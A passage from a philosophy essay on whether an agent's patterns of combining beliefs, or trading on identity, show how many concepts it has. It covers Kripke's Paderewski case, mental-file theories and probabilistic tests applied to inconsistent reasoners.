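
Peter trades on identity within each circle but not between them, so by this test he has two concepts. The last row makes this result more convincing. When Peter learns who the statesman was, he gets no better at reasoning and forgets nothing. He gains one premise, of the kind that a thinker with two concepts would lack, and the missing conclusions follow.

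An observer can apply this test to any two of Peter's uses of the name, without sorting them in advance, by finding out whether Peter combines them. After enough comparisons, the uses fall into a pianist group and a statesman group. The test produces separate groups only if, whenever Peter can combine one use with a second and the second with a third, he can also combine the first with the third.

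### Two explanations of the pattern

On one account, Peter has two mental files. A mental file is a supposed store of information that the thinker treats as being about one thing. Recanati, in *Mental Files and Identity*, holds that thinkers combine information freely within a file but not between files. Someone who has "Cicero was bald" in one file and "Tully was well read" in another cannot conclude that some bald man was well read, even though Cicero was Tully. Peter similarly has information about the Paris concert in one file and about the office of prime minister in the other.

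A file refers to a particular thing because the thinker has some way of getting information about that thing, such as seeing it or hearing others talk about it. The information in the file can be mistaken or incomplete without changing what the file refers to. Goodman and Gray note that two files may even contain exactly the same information. Pierre's files for "Platon" and "Plato" could be like this.

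When Peter learns that the pianist was the statesman, he might merge his files into one. Recanati thinks that accepting an identity more often links two files, so that information can pass between them. Linking is safer because a thinker may not be certain of the identity and can easily undo a link. It also lets a thinker keep both ways of thinking about a person. Someone who sees a man cutting his grass and recognises him as Noam Chomsky can still think of him both as the man in front of her and as the person she has read about.

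Given this distinction, Peter may still have two concepts just after he hears the news. At first he may reach each new conclusion through the premise that the two are the same man, and later he may stop needing that premise. Goodsell describes an intermediate stage with Superman and Clark Kent. After Lois learns that they are the same, she may copy "is brave" from her Superman file into her Clark file. She can then combine it directly with what she knows about Clark, though the two files remain separate. We could test how far Peter has got by making him doubt the news. If his files are merely linked, he should easily go back to his old groups of beliefs. If he has merged them, he will have to work out which man he learned each fact about.

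Kit Fine's *Semantic Relationism* (2007) offers an explanation without files. Fine calls two uses coordinated when they represent a thing as the same. According to García-Carpintero's *Coordination* (2025), Fine's test is whether someone who understands what is said could sensibly ask whether the two uses pick out the same thing. One can sensibly ask this about "Hesperus is identical to Phosphorus" but not about "Hesperus is identical to itself". Fine holds that coordination is a relation between uses that we cannot derive from what each use means by itself. So Peter's uses of "Paderewski" can all have the same referent and, taken singly, the same meaning, while only some pairs of them are coordinated. Repeating a name is not enough for coordination. García-Carpintero remarks that even "Hesperus is Hesperus" can mean that this Hesperus is that other Hesperus.

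The two accounts group Peter's uses in the same way but disagree about whether there must be a mental file behind each group. Goodman and Gray argue that file theorists could keep nearly everything they want by talking of coordination and dropping files. Their slogan is that there is mental filing but there are no mental files. Clarke replies that something must cause a thinker's disposition to combine certain beliefs. He calls whatever does this in her cognitive system a file, because it works like a manila folder that leads an office worker to treat the papers inside as concerning one client. He leaves open what the file is made of. If Clarke is right, an observer who counts groups of uses is also counting causes inside the thinker, and other evidence about those causes could confirm or correct the count.

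### What makes two beliefs part of one file

Saying that Peter has two files explains little unless we know what it takes to have two. Goodman and Gray report that Recanati once distinguished files by the relations through which they gather information. They describe a birdwatcher who sees a bird's yellow bill, then its long graduated tail, and concludes that it is a yellow-billed cuckoo. A week later she recognises the same bird, sees that it is healthy, and infers that some yellow-billed cuckoo is healthy. She seems to trade on identity both times. But the second inference combines information gathered through two relations, watching the bird and recognising it later, so on this proposal it combines two files.

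Goodsell argues that we should count two of a thinker's beliefs at a given time as being in the same file if and only if she can trade on the identity of a representation in one and a representation in the other. On Goodsell's argument, a thinker who can trade on the identity of two representations treats them as being about one thing, so they must be in one file or in linked files. They cannot be merely in linked files, because she would then need the link. Conversely, if they are in one file, she already treats them as being about one thing, so she can trade on their identity without a further premise.

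Other proposals do worse. One that Goodsell considers is that two pieces of information share a file whenever the thinker takes them to be about the same thing. Someone who hears a bird, sees a bird and judges that they are the same bird would then have only one file, which conflicts with Recanati's distinction between linking and merging. Another option is to ask whether the thinker, given how she acquired the information, ever had to judge that the two things were one. Goodsell objects with a version of Donald Davidson's swampman, a physical duplicate of a person that a storm creates by chance. The duplicate has no history, but it would draw and refuse the same inferences as the original, so it should have the same files.

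The criterion applies only to beliefs held at the same time. Goodsell explains that someone who believes one thing today and its opposite next week may have changed her mind, and we do not need two files to make sense of her. The same may be true of the man who calls his brother trustworthy on Monday and untrustworthy on Thursday. His statements pose a problem like Peter's only if he still holds Monday's opinion on Thursday.

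### Is the account circular?

Files are supposed to help determine what a thinker's beliefs are about, so it would be circular to identify files by what the thinker knows or believes about which things are the same. Goodsell instead identifies them by how representations work in reasoning, which she takes to be settled before we ask what the representations mean. In practice we pick out a representation by its content, as in "Peter's belief that Paderewski is playing on Friday". But we can know the content first even if the representation's role in reasoning comes first in the explanation.

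A harder objection is that files are supposed to explain trading on identity, yet we say that a thinker has one file because she can trade on identity. Goodsell replies that whether the objection succeeds depends on what kind of claim the criterion is, and she compares it with several others.

If the criterion is a definition, the charge is fair. Pica is by definition the persistent eating of things that are not food, so saying that Olivia has pica doesn't explain why she eats such things. The criterion might instead give marks for recognising a shared file, as yellowness and density are marks for recognising gold. A ring is yellow and dense because it is gold, and a thinker can trade on identity because her beliefs share a file. The criterion would then probably have exceptions, since fool's gold also looks like gold. It might also state a necessary truth, as "water is H₂O" does. It would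 then be informative, but neither side would explain the other. Goodsell also mentions the deflationary view that talk of files is a metaphor standing in for a theory nobody yet has. She doesn't choose between these options.

If "two concepts" is only a label for Peter's refusal to combine his beliefs, the label is correct but does not explain the refusal. To treat the refusal as evidence that he has two concepts, we need something like the gold view, on which his behaviour is a sign of how his thinking is organised. Such signs can mislead, so on this view someone might fail to combine two uses of a term even though both uses express the same concept.

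### Two attacks on sameness of file

Onofri (2015), in *Mental Files and Rational Inferences*, raises a dilemma for Recanati's theory. If the premises of certain inferences involve strictly the same file, then files cannot be modes of presentation, the ways of thinking about a thing that Frege's puzzles seem to require. If the premises involve the same file only loosely, then sameness of file does not explain why the inferences are rational.

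The birdwatcher shows how the problem can arise. If she has strictly one file throughout, that file covers both seeing the bird and recognising it a week later, which look like two ways of thinking of it. If she has two closely connected files that we call "the same" for convenience, the connection supports her inference and their sameness explains nothing. Goodsell's criterion keeps strict sameness and meets the minimum requirement on modes of presentation: someone who doesn't realise that two things are one cannot trade on their identity, so they have two files. But the criterion no longer ties a file to one way of gaining information, which was part of why files seemed explanatory. Onofri's dilemma therefore weakens the theory of files more than it weakens the test, which we can state without mentioning files.

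Ángel Pinillos raises a problem for the test. It concerns de jure coreference, in which meaning alone seems to guarantee that two terms refer to the same thing if they refer at all. In one of his examples, reported by García-Carpintero, scientists are debating whether to investigate both Hesperus and Phosphorus. When they learn that these are one planet, they immediately send probes "there". The word "there" seems guaranteed to refer to the same place as "Hesperus", and also to the same place as "Phosphorus". But "Hesperus" and "Phosphorus" are not guaranteed to refer to the same place as each other, since the scientists had to discover that they did. If trading on identity works this way, it does not divide uses into separate groups, and we cannot count concepts by counting groups.

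Part of the disagreement is about what is guaranteed. Under a weak guarantee, if both terms refer, they refer to the same thing. Under a strong one, if either term refers, both refer to the same thing. Suppose that A and B refer to different things and C refers to nothing. The weak condition then holds between A and C and between C and B, because one term in each pair fails to refer, but it does not hold between A and B. The strong condition cannot fail in this way, because if it holds between A and C and between C and B, and A refers, then C and B must both refer to the same thing as A. *Coreference De Jure* accordingly distinguishes two sorts of guaranteed coreference and holds that only one of them is transitive.

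Some replies reject Pinillos's reading of his examples. García-Carpintero reports that Goodsell and Filipe Drapeau Vieira Contim constructed parallel cases in which the supposed identity is a mistake. In those cases, it is doubtful that "there" refers to anything, or that meaning ever guaranteed its link to both names. Drapeau Vieira Contim (2016), in *Mental Files and Non-Transitive De Jure Coreference*, also discusses slash-terms, which join two names with a stroke, such as "Hesperus/Phosphorus", and concludes that such a term can have guaranteed coreference with at most one of the simple names in a given context. García-Carpintero shares some of Pinillos's intuitions about these cases, but his own account doesn't depend on transitivity.

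Pinillos's scientists have just accepted an identity, which also matters for counting concepts. They may use it as a premise when they connect "there" with at least one of the names. If so, they are not trading on identity for that pair. Before Peter learns about the statesman, he has no use of "Paderewski" that he connects with both groups. Afterwards he may have such uses, and it may then be unclear for a while how many concepts he has.

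### The man who cannot tell that he has moved

Paul Boghossian's work on transparency suggests that thinkers can treat two different things as one when they draw inferences. Goodsell develops a version of Boghossian's case in which Antoine grows up on Earth and once sees the singer Pavarotti swimming in a lake. On his twentieth birthday, someone moves him without his knowledge to Twin Earth, which has its own Pavarotti. Over the next thirty years, he often hears this second Pavarotti sing. He then attends a talk where the second Pavarotti mentions that he has never swum. Antoine remembers the lake and concludes that the speaker is lying.

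If Antoine's memory is about the first man and his new belief is about the second, he has equivocated, like someone who reasons from a premise about a river bank to a conclusion about a lender. That person could correct the mistake by thinking, but Antoine could reflect for as long as he liked and find nothing wrong.

Boghossian discusses two principles, that a thinker can know without investigating the world when two of her thoughts have the same content, and that she can also know this way when they have different contents. Antoine seems to be a counterexample to the second principle. Struble (2013), in *Common-Sense Rationalism about Univocal Reasoning*, describes a general tension between such transparency of content and the view that content depends on a thinker's surroundings, because rationality involves being able to reason reliably without equivocating.

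Goodsell sets out the problem as three claims that cannot all be true:

1. A thinker trades on the identity of two representations only if they have the same referent.
2. Antoine trades on identity when he concludes that the man is lying.
3. His memory and his new belief are about different men.

Denying the second claim would only postpone the problem. As long as thinkers sometimes combine separately formed beliefs by taking for granted that they are about the same thing, we can describe a case in which those beliefs came from different things. In one of Goodsell's examples, Luc watches a gull fly towards him and does not notice when another gull replaces it. We also cannot say that Luc or Antoine tacitly relies on a false belief that the two things are one. In *Confusion and explanation*, Goodman uses Campbell's argument against this type of account and concludes that such accounts fail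 to explain the inferences that confused people draw.

Goodsell rejects the third claim. Boghossian supports it with what he calls a platitude, that if someone knew something and has forgotten nothing, she still knows it. Since Antoine once knew that the first Pavarotti was swimming, he must still have a belief about that man. Goodsell replies that a thinker can keep a mental representation while its content changes, so Boghossian's appeal to the platitude assumes what he needs to show. A memory also need not be about whatever caused it. If Martha sees Frank across the road, takes him for Humphrey and later recalls that Humphrey was wearing red shoes, it is natural to say that her belief is about Humphrey. Goodsell holds that everything in a file at one time has the same referent, if it has one. Antoine's file might have referred to the first man, then to nobody, and finally to the second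 man as information about the second man accumulated.

García-Carpintero gives up the demand for transparency. He treats the impression that two uses are about the same thing as a fallible ground for combining them, much as looking red is a fallible ground for believing that something is red. In an example he takes from Krista Lawlor, Wally points to Udo and says that Udo needs a haircut. Zach means to agree but is looking at someone else when he says "He sure does." Zach has the impression that they are talking about the same man, but he may well be wrong.

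On either view, Antoine has one concept by this test, because he combines what he learned at the lake with what he heard at the talk. His name "Pavarotti" is a confused term, one that its user applies to two things while taking them to be one. This makes him the reverse of Peter, who has two concepts of one man. The test shows how an agent groups its uses of a term, not how many things the agent applies the term to. So Antoine can learn by reflection that he treats all his Pavarotti memories as being about one man, but not whether they are.

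### Would the agent otherwise have combined?

Combining two beliefs without an identity premise is good evidence that an agent has one concept. A failure to combine them is harder to interpret. Goodsell notes that a thinker who believes that a is F, and then learns that a is G, may not infer that something is both. She may be so sure that nothing is both F and G that she gives up her belief that a is F. She still took both beliefs to be about one thing, since otherwise they would not have conflicted.

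Memory lapses cause a different problem. In Goodsell's example, Alexandra knows that Oliver Cromwell was born in Huntingdon but can't bring it to mind when asked, so she can't then infer that a Lord Protector was born in Huntingdon. Nobody would conclude from this that she has two concepts of Cromwell. When she remembers the fact hours later, she needs no extra premise to connect it with the rest of what she knows about him. Goodsell therefore proposes that "can trade on identity" should mean what the thinker could do if both beliefs were available to her for reasoning.

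This saves the criterion, but it makes the evidence more demanding. Failure to combine is evidence of two concepts only if the agent would otherwise have combined. We can put this as a ratio of probabilities:

P(no combination | two concepts) ÷ P(no combination | one concept)

How strongly a failure to combine two beliefs supports two concepts depends on how much more likely the failure is if the agent has two concepts than if it has one. Suppose an agent with two concepts would never combine the beliefs. If the same agent with one concept would miss the inference once in a hundred times, a failure is a hundred times as likely with two concepts as with one. If it would miss the inference nine times in ten, a failure is only about 1.1 times as likely with two concepts, so it is almost no evidence for them.

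Kripke describes Peter as a careful reasoner, so he is very unlikely to miss an inference. For most agents, we would need separate evidence that they would not miss it. Agents can fail to combine two beliefs because of tiredness, lack of interest, poor recall or fragmentation, the division of an agent's beliefs into bodies that guide it in different situations. The man with conflicting opinions of his brother may never have considered them together. To use his case as evidence, we would at least have to remind him on Thursday of what he said on Monday and see whether he tries to resolve the conflict or replies, as Peter would, that he was talking about someone else.

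## Why inconsistent inferences undermine the test

Apart from his mistake about Paderewski, Peter reasons faultlessly. Many agents are less orderly. They contradict themselves about one man without ever supposing that there are two, or draw an easy conclusion in the morning and miss it in the afternoon. We can still put pairs of beliefs to such an agent and record which pairs it combines, but there is an argument that the record will not reveal how many concepts it has:

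1. The test treats an agent's failure to combine two beliefs as a sign that they contain different concepts.
2. A failure is a sign of this only if it is more likely when the beliefs contain different concepts than when they share one.
3. An inconsistent agent fails to combine beliefs about as often when they share a concept as when they contain different ones.
4. So an inconsistent agent's failure to combine two beliefs is not a sign that they contain different concepts.

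### Are the premises true?

Someone might reject the first premise because Goodsell's criterion makes the inability to combine part of what it is to have two files, not merely a sign of it. But an observer sees only what the agent does on particular occasions, so she still has to infer that inability from failures to combine.

The second premise follows from the ratio of probabilities given earlier, and it is true of evidence in general.

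The third premise is true of some inconsistent agents and false of others. If the man with conflicting opinions of his brother had combined "my brother is trustworthy" with "my brother is not trustworthy", he would probably have noticed the conflict. So an unnoticed contradiction involves a failure to combine beliefs, whether or not the man has a second concept. But he may combine all his other beliefs about his brother, so one contradiction doesn't make the premise true of him. The premise is true of an agent that misses simple inferences often and on many subjects.

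In *Logic for Equivocators* (1982), the philosopher David Lewis recalls failing to notice a conflict among his own beliefs, a failure that can be explained without a second concept. He used to think that Nassau Street ran roughly east–west, that the nearby railway ran roughly north–south, and that the two were roughly parallel. By "roughly" he meant to within 20 degrees, so any two of these beliefs could be true together but not all three. When he noticed the conflict, he decided that both ran northeast–southwest, rather than that there were two streets or two railways.

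### Mistakes and the inferences that count

A defender of the test who wants to set lapses aside has to say which inferences belong to the concept. If an inferential role includes every inference the agent is disposed to make or to miss, the agent's mistakes become part of the concept. If the role includes only correct inferences, we have to know which concept the agent has before we can tell which inferences are correct.

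In *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), Kripke raised the problem about mistakes. A sceptic, whose argument Kripke draws from Wittgenstein's writings, asks what makes it true that someone meant addition by "plus". If she has never added a number larger than 56, her past answers fit both addition and a function that gives the sum when both numbers are below 57 and gives 5 otherwise. An obvious reply is that she meant addition because she was disposed to give the sum of any two numbers. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke's Wittgenstein*, the sceptic answers that people can be disposed to make systematic mistakes. Suppose she would answer 10 to "6 + 5", 11 to "6 + 6" and 12 to "6 + 7". If she means whatever function fits her dispositions, these answers are correct for some function other than addition, whereas we want to say that she means addition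 and gets the sums wrong.

The same thing happens when we count concepts. Suppose the man never thinks of his brother's debts when he is planning a family holiday with him. If all his dispositions count, "my brother" has one role when he talks about money and another when he talks about holidays. He then has two concepts and has overlooked nothing. On this view, no agent can fail to combine two beliefs that share a concept, because the failure would make the concepts different. That would refute the third premise, but only by making lapses impossible by definition.

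Counting only correct inferences would make the test circular, because the observer would have to know how many concepts the man has of his brother before she could tell which of his inferences are correct. If he has one, he ought to conclude that someone with debts is coming on the holiday, and failing to do so is a lapse. If he has two, he needs an identity premise to reach that conclusion, and drawing it without one would be an equivocation.

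Appealing to ideal conditions doesn't obviously help. Kripke's sceptic considers this move for numbers too large for anyone to add. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that we could describe the ideal conditions physically, for example by supposing the person had a much bigger brain, but nobody knows what she would then answer, and she might go insane. We could instead suppose that she succeeded in carrying out her intentions for "plus", but this assumes that we know what she intends. An observer of the man with the brother is better placed, because she can make sure that he is awake and paying attention. But she can't ask what he would infer "if he reasoned correctly" without assuming how many concepts he has.

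In *Semantic Dispositionalism without Exceptions*, Båve argues that Kripke's example demands too much. Nobody can add every pair of numbers, but almost anyone can infer p from "p and q". On his first version of the account, a person has AND if she would make the simple inferences with it immediately whenever she considered them for an appropriate time and had no motivating reason against them. He thinks these two conditions cover every psychological cause of failure, including fatigue, drugs and strange views about logic. He therefore needs neither a long list of exceptions nor the phrase "other things being equal", which is hard to explain without making the account trivial. Some failures have no psychological cause, as when a neuron doesn't fire. To allow for them, he requires only that the person would make the inferences sufficiently often.

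Combining two beliefs about one man is also a very simple inference, so we could adopt Båve's conditions for the test. We would show the thinker both premises and ask him to consider the conclusion. This improves the test, because he will now draw conclusions that he missed only because he had never thought of the two premises together. But Peter can also consider whether a prime minister is playing in Paris, and he has a motivating reason against that conclusion, his belief that there are two Paderewskis. If any such reason excuses a failure, Peter's refusal is no evidence that he has two concepts. To count it as evidence, we would have to make an exception for this one reason, and we would make it because we already regard the reason as a sign of two concepts. Another agent might consider the inference, have no reason against it and still draw it only some of the time. The result for that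 agent depends on how often counts as sufficiently often. That threshold matters little for AND, because few people often fail to infer p from "p and q".

In *Answering Kripke's Skeptic*, Jackman proposes a holistic way of recognising mistakes. All of a person's uses and dispositions together determine what she means, and a particular use is a mistake if it conflicts with others that are more firmly entrenched. Someone who calls a distant raccoon a cat in poor light is mistaken, because she would call it a raccoon if she came closer, and she believes that cats don't turn into raccoons when people approach them. We can recognise her error without first listing the correct uses.

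This works well for occasional errors in otherwise steady inferences, but an inconsistent agent's inferences may not be steady. If the man combines beliefs about his brother roughly as often as he fails to, neither habit is entrenched enough for us to count the other as a mistake. Jackman compares meaning to the centre of gravity of a person's use. But two separate piles of sand also have a common centre of gravity, in the empty space between them, so we have to know there is one pile before we can take the centre as its location.

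### A contradiction entails everything

An account based on commitments might seem to avoid these problems. On a normative view like Robert Brandom's, we look at what an agent's beliefs commit it to and can ignore the inferences it happens to miss. But if an agent has contradictory beliefs and we work out its commitments by classical logic, the standard logic of textbooks, it is committed to everything. Let "Mp" stand for "Paderewski had musical talent", and let Q be any sentence at all, such as "Leeds is in Peru":

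1. Mp.
2. So Mp or Q.
3. Not Mp.
4. So Q.

The second line follows from the first because an "or" sentence is true if at least one side is true. The last line follows because the third line rules out one side of the "or" sentence, so the other must be true. Logicians call this last step disjunctive syllogism, and they call the rule that a contradiction entails every sentence *ex falso quodlibet*.

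Anna's other beliefs gave "Tom" and "T. Hale" different roles. An agent committed to every sentence is committed to the same sentences about Tom as about T. Hale, so these commitments no longer distinguish the names. The contradiction need not involve either name. If Lewis had known both names, his beliefs about Nassau Street would have been enough to erase the difference in their roles for him.

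Some logicians respond by weakening logic so that contradictions no longer entail everything. Richard Routley and Graham Priest argued that some sentences may be both true and false, in which case the derivation can lead from truths to a falsehood. Lewis rejects this outright but admits that he can't defend his rejection on grounds they would accept. He thinks that people usually contain their contradictions by fragmentation, and he counts a sentence as true according to someone's beliefs if it is true according to at least one fragment of them. "Nassau Street runs east–west", "the railway runs north–south" and "they are parallel" can then each be true according to someone's beliefs, even though their conjunction is not. This blocks the derivation of Q, but it also means that a person who believes p and believes q is not necessarily committed to "p and q". An agent's beliefs therefore don't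 always require the inference that we test for.

Lewis also considers ambiguity as a reason for weakening logic. In "Scrooge walked along the bank on his way to the bank", we naturally take the first "bank" to mean a riverside and the second to mean a lender. If we may accept a sentence whenever it is true on some reading, even a mixed one like this, disjunctive syllogism is unsafe. We might accept "A or B" because A is true on one reading, accept "not A" because A is false on another, and conclude B, which may be false on every reading.

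If Peter has two concepts, the derivation of Q from his beliefs contains this mistake, because he accepts the first line with the pianist in mind and the third with the statesman in mind. His beliefs are then consistent and don't commit him to the claim that Leeds is in Peru. If he has only one concept, his beliefs are inconsistent and do commit him to that claim. We therefore can't use his commitments to find out how many concepts he has, because we need to know how many he has to work out his commitments.

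We could use a logic that tolerates ambiguity, but the test wouldn't work with it. Lewis discusses only "and", "or" and "not", but we can extend the point to names and nouns. "The bank is muddy" and "the bank charges interest" may each be true on some reading, although nothing muddy charges interest. A logic that is safe for ambiguous terms therefore can't allow the step from "a is F" and "a is G" to "something is both F and G". Classical logic allows it, provided we read "a" the same way throughout. Lewis imagines a pessimist who thinks ambiguity is everywhere and can't tell whether his premises are true together on any such uniform reading. An observer of an inconsistent agent is in much the same position.

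### Splitting terms to remove contradictions

An observer can also avoid the explosion by dividing terms. She replaces "Mp" and "not Mp" with "Mp1" and "not Mp2", which are as consistent as "Tom is tall" and "Anna is not tall". If she gives every use of every name and predicate its own number, sentences will share only logical words like "not" and "something", and almost every contradiction will disappear. The few that remain come from the logical words alone, as in "something is not identical to itself".

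This method works for nearly any set of sentences, so its success with a particular agent is very weak evidence that the agent has a second concept. The contradiction also doesn't show which term to divide. We could divide the predicate instead of the name, since "M1p" and "not M2p" are also consistent. Paderewski might have had one sort of musical talent and lacked another. In Peter's case, we have reason to divide the name because he himself distinguishes between two men.

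Dividing one concept into two can force further divisions. Pierre may take England and Angleterre for two countries, and he may also know that London and Londres each contain Buckingham Palace. Kripke points out that Pierre then has to take "Buckingham Palace" and "le Palais de Buckingham" for two palaces as well. Pierre does keep these apart, so an observer who divides all the terms is following Pierre's thinking. With the man and his brother, she might have to invent the further divisions. To keep the two supposed brothers apart, she would have to say that the man thinks of two mothers, two childhood homes and two weddings, although he shows no sign of making these distinctions.

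An observer can check the consequences of dividing a term into two concepts. Suppose the man says on Monday that his brother lives in Hull and on Thursday that his brother has bought a van. If "brother" expressed a different concept on each day, he should need a further premise to conclude that someone in Hull has bought a van. If he draws the conclusion at once, the division removes one contradiction but turns an ordinary inference into an equivocation. The more often the observer divides the term to remove a contradiction, the more of these equivocations he creates, until each use has its own concept and every inference that combines two uses is a fallacy.

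### How irrational may we take an agent to be?

Philosophers who write about interpretation have tried to limit how much error and inconsistency we may attribute to a speaker. Some of their proposals discourage splitting, but others encourage it.

Under Donald Davidson's principle of charity, an interpreter has to treat speakers as largely right and consistent by the interpreter's own standards. In an example from *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme* (1974), a man with good eyesight and a clear view sees a ketch and calls it a yawl, a similar sailing boat with its rear mast in a different position. Davidson thinks the man is more likely to be using "yawl" in his own way than to be wrong about where the mast is. If we applied the principle to one pair of sentences at a time, we would divide "my brother" into two concepts whenever doing so removed a contradiction.

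But Davidson applied charity to a speaker's language as a whole. He wanted a theory with a finite number of basic rules that gives the meaning of every sentence the speaker might utter, including new ones. His approach therefore allows an interpreter to split "Paderewski" by giving it two rules, if she can say when each applies. She can't give it a separate rule for every use, because her theory would then give no meaning to the next sentence that contains the name.

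Whether charity favours one concept or two also depends on what it should maximise. Jackman lists truth, coherence and psychological typicality among the candidates. An interpreter who maximises coherence has some reason to split "my brother" into two concepts. One who maximises psychological typicality has reason not to, because many people have mixed opinions of a brother and very few have two concepts of an only brother.

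Jackman himself favours working out which sentences the speaker would still accept after noticing and resolving all conflicts, then choosing the meanings that would make those sentences true. When we point out the conflict to the man with the brother, he will probably give up one of his opinions, so we don't need a second concept to make sense of him. Peter will keep both of his sentences and explain that he is talking about two men. But this version of charity also works only if the agent is fairly stable. If the man gives up his good opinion of his brother today, returns to it tomorrow and then gives up the bad one, it is unclear which sentences he would still accept after resolving all conflicts.

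W. V. Quine's discussion of deviant logic in *Philosophy of Logic* (1970) is about someone who accepts a contradiction openly, though it is sometimes taken to show that nobody can believe a contradiction. Quine imagines a person who accepts some sentences of the form "p and not p", and replies that this person has changed the subject, because his "not" no longer expresses negation. Like Davidson, Quine prefers to reinterpret a word rather than attribute an absurd belief. But the man with the brother accepts one sentence on Monday and another on Thursday, and would reject their conjunction if anyone put it to him. Nothing in this suggests that he means something unusual by "not". And if Peter did say in one sentence that Paderewski was musical and not musical, we might do better to reinterpret "musical" than "not".

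Christopher Cherniak's *Minimal Rationality* (1986) gives more direct support for leaving terms undivided. Cherniak argues that perfect consistency is far too much to require of a creature for it to have beliefs at all. Checking 138 independent beliefs for consistency with a truth table would take 2¹³⁸ rows, and a computer that checked each row in the time light takes to cross a proton would still need longer than the age of the universe. Cherniak requires only that an agent make some of the sound inferences that would be useful to it and remove some of its inconsistencies.

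By this standard, the man with the brother can have a single concept, contradict himself and still be rational enough to have beliefs, so an observer doesn't have to give him a second concept. But minimal rationality doesn't settle how many concepts he has, because "some" covers many rates of success. An agent that combines half of its beliefs about its brother could meet Cherniak's requirement with one concept or with two.

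### When combining is not transitive

The figures in this example are invented. Suppose the man talks about his brother at work, at home and at his football club, and call these uses a, b and c. When we give him one premise from work and one from home, he combines them 90% of the time. The rate is also 90% for home and the club, but only 10% for work and the club.

The test sorts uses into separate concepts only if combining is transitive. If two uses share a concept when the agent combines them more than half the time, then a shares a concept with b, and b with c, but a doesn't share one with c, which is impossible. Any other cut-off between 10% and 90% gives the same result. A cut-off below 10% puts all three uses under one concept and a cut-off above 90% gives three concepts, so no cut-off gives two.

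Unstable concepts can't explain the man's inferences if the way he groups the three uses doesn't depend on which pair we ask about. If he grouped the uses afresh on each occasion and combined exactly those he had grouped together, he would group a with b on 90% of occasions and b with c on 90%. Both groupings would have to occur together on at least 80% of occasions, and whenever they did, a would also be grouped with c. He would therefore combine work premises with club premises at least 80% of the time, but he does so only 10% of the time.

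So something must affect the pairs differently. The man may have one concept and particular difficulty thinking of work and the club together. Or he may have two concepts and understand "my brother" at home in whichever way suits the other premise. The percentages don't favour either explanation.

### Six successes in ten

The second invented example has only one pair of uses. We give an agent ten trials, each with one premise from Monday and one from Thursday, and it combines them in six. Suppose that an agent with one concept would succeed on 70% of such trials. An agent with two might still combine the premises half the time, perhaps because seeing the same words side by side suggests that they are about one man. If s is the chance of combining on each trial and the trials are independent, the probability of exactly six successes in ten is:

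210 × s⁶ × (1 − s)⁴

The 210 is the number of ways to arrange six successes among ten trials. The probability of six successes is 0.200 with one concept (s = 0.7) and 0.205 with two (s = 0.5), so the result is about 1.02 times as likely with two concepts. An observer who first thought the two hypotheses equally probable should now give two concepts a probability of about 50.6%.

Running more than ten trials would only partly solve the problem. A thousand trials would give a good estimate of how often the agent combines the premises, but they wouldn't show how often it would do so if it had one concept. We assumed the figures of 70% and 50%. An agent with one concept that combines the premises 60% of the time produces the same distribution of totals as an agent with two concepts that also combines them 60% of the time. This problem arises for any agent whose answers vary from trial to trial,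 including a language model.

This problem doesn't arise for Peter, because the two hypotheses predict very different results for him. Suppose he would combine the premises 99% of the time if he had one concept and 1% of the time if he had two. Then he would have about a 90% chance of combining them in all ten trials if he had one concept, and about the same chance of never combining them if he had two. If he combined them in six of the ten trials, that would be extremely unlikely on either hypothesis, and we would suspect that we had misjudged his reasoning.

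### Scattered and systematic failures

A total of six successes doesn't show which pairs of premises the agent combined. Suppose that before running any trials, we divide the agent's uses into two groups according to where it learned the information. In ten new trials, the agent succeeds in all six that combine premises from the same group and fails in all four that combine premises from different groups.

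At the same success rates as before, an agent with one concept combines any pair with probability 0.7, so the probability of this exact record is 0.7⁶ × 0.3⁴. An agent with a separate concept for each group combines premises within a group with probability 0.7 and across groups with probability 0.5, which gives 0.7⁶ × 0.5⁴. The second figure is about 7.7 times the first, although the agent has again combined six pairs out of ten. If it failed on twelve pairs across the groups instead of four, the ratio would be about 460. Even an agent that makes many mistakes can therefore provide evidence of two concepts, if it fails where we would expect an agent with two concepts to fail.

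The observer has to choose the groups before she sees the results. If each trial uses different premises, she can always draw a boundary afterwards so that the premises of every failed inference fall in different groups and those of every successful one fall in the same group. This would work for any agent, as would numbering each use of a name. She needs an independent reason for the boundary, such as the two circles in which Peter learned the name.

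Pierre's failures are systematic in this sense, and they go well beyond missing the contradiction in his beliefs. Kripke notes that if Pierre believes "London is not pretty" in English and "London is pretty if New York is" in French, he won't infer that New York is not pretty. As with Peter, one missing premise, here that Londres is London, would repair both this failure and his failure to see the contradiction. We can test whether an inconsistent agent lacks such a premise by supplying it. If we tell the man that the brother he mentioned on Monday is the one he mentioned on Thursday, he will reply that of course he is. If he still misses as many inferences as before, he wasn't missing them because he didn't know the two were the same brother.

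The difficulty of the missed inferences is also evidence. Cherniak argued that some inferences are harder than others for a given kind of creature, so we should expect an agent to miss mainly the hard ones. If an agent follows long arguments within each group of uses but misses one-step inferences between groups, poor reasoning in general doesn't explain the pattern well.

The ratio of 7.7 compares the hypothesis that the agent has two concepts with the hypothesis that the agent has one concept and is equally likely to lapse on every pair. It doesn't cover the possibility that the agent has one concept and something else keeps the groups apart. Egan (2021) observes in *Fragmented Models of Belief* that information can be available to a person for some purposes and not for others. Lewis's beliefs about Nassau Street, for example, were divided in an orderly way, with different beliefs guiding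 him in different situations, but he had only one concept of the street.

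## Other explanations of an inconsistent pattern

When an agent's inferences conflict, an observer has to rule out other explanations before concluding that it has a second concept. The four main alternatives are that the agent has one concept and contradictory beliefs, one concept in a fragmented mind, a confused term, or a concept whose own rules conflict.

### One concept and contradictory beliefs

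Ruth believes that her train leaves at 9.40, that the station is half an hour's walk away, and that she will catch the train if she sets off on foot at 9.20. These beliefs can't all be true. All of them guide her as she packs, and she would see the conflict if she added half an hour to 9.20. She has one concept of the train, and her failure to do the sum is a lapse. Nobody would explain her mistake by saying that she has one concept of the train that leaves at 9.40 and another of the train she expects to catch.

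Ruth doesn't lack any information. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz makes the same point about a chess player who doesn't realise that his move allows an easy checkmate, and calls this a problem of access rather than ignorance. Some theorists model such failures by supposing that the player gives some probability to an impossible situation in which the move is safe. Schwarz objects that there is no plausible account of this situation. The player never thought, for example, that his opponent couldn't move her bishop. Similarly, Ruth doesn't imagine that half an hour after 9.20 is 9.40.

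### One concept in a fragmented mind

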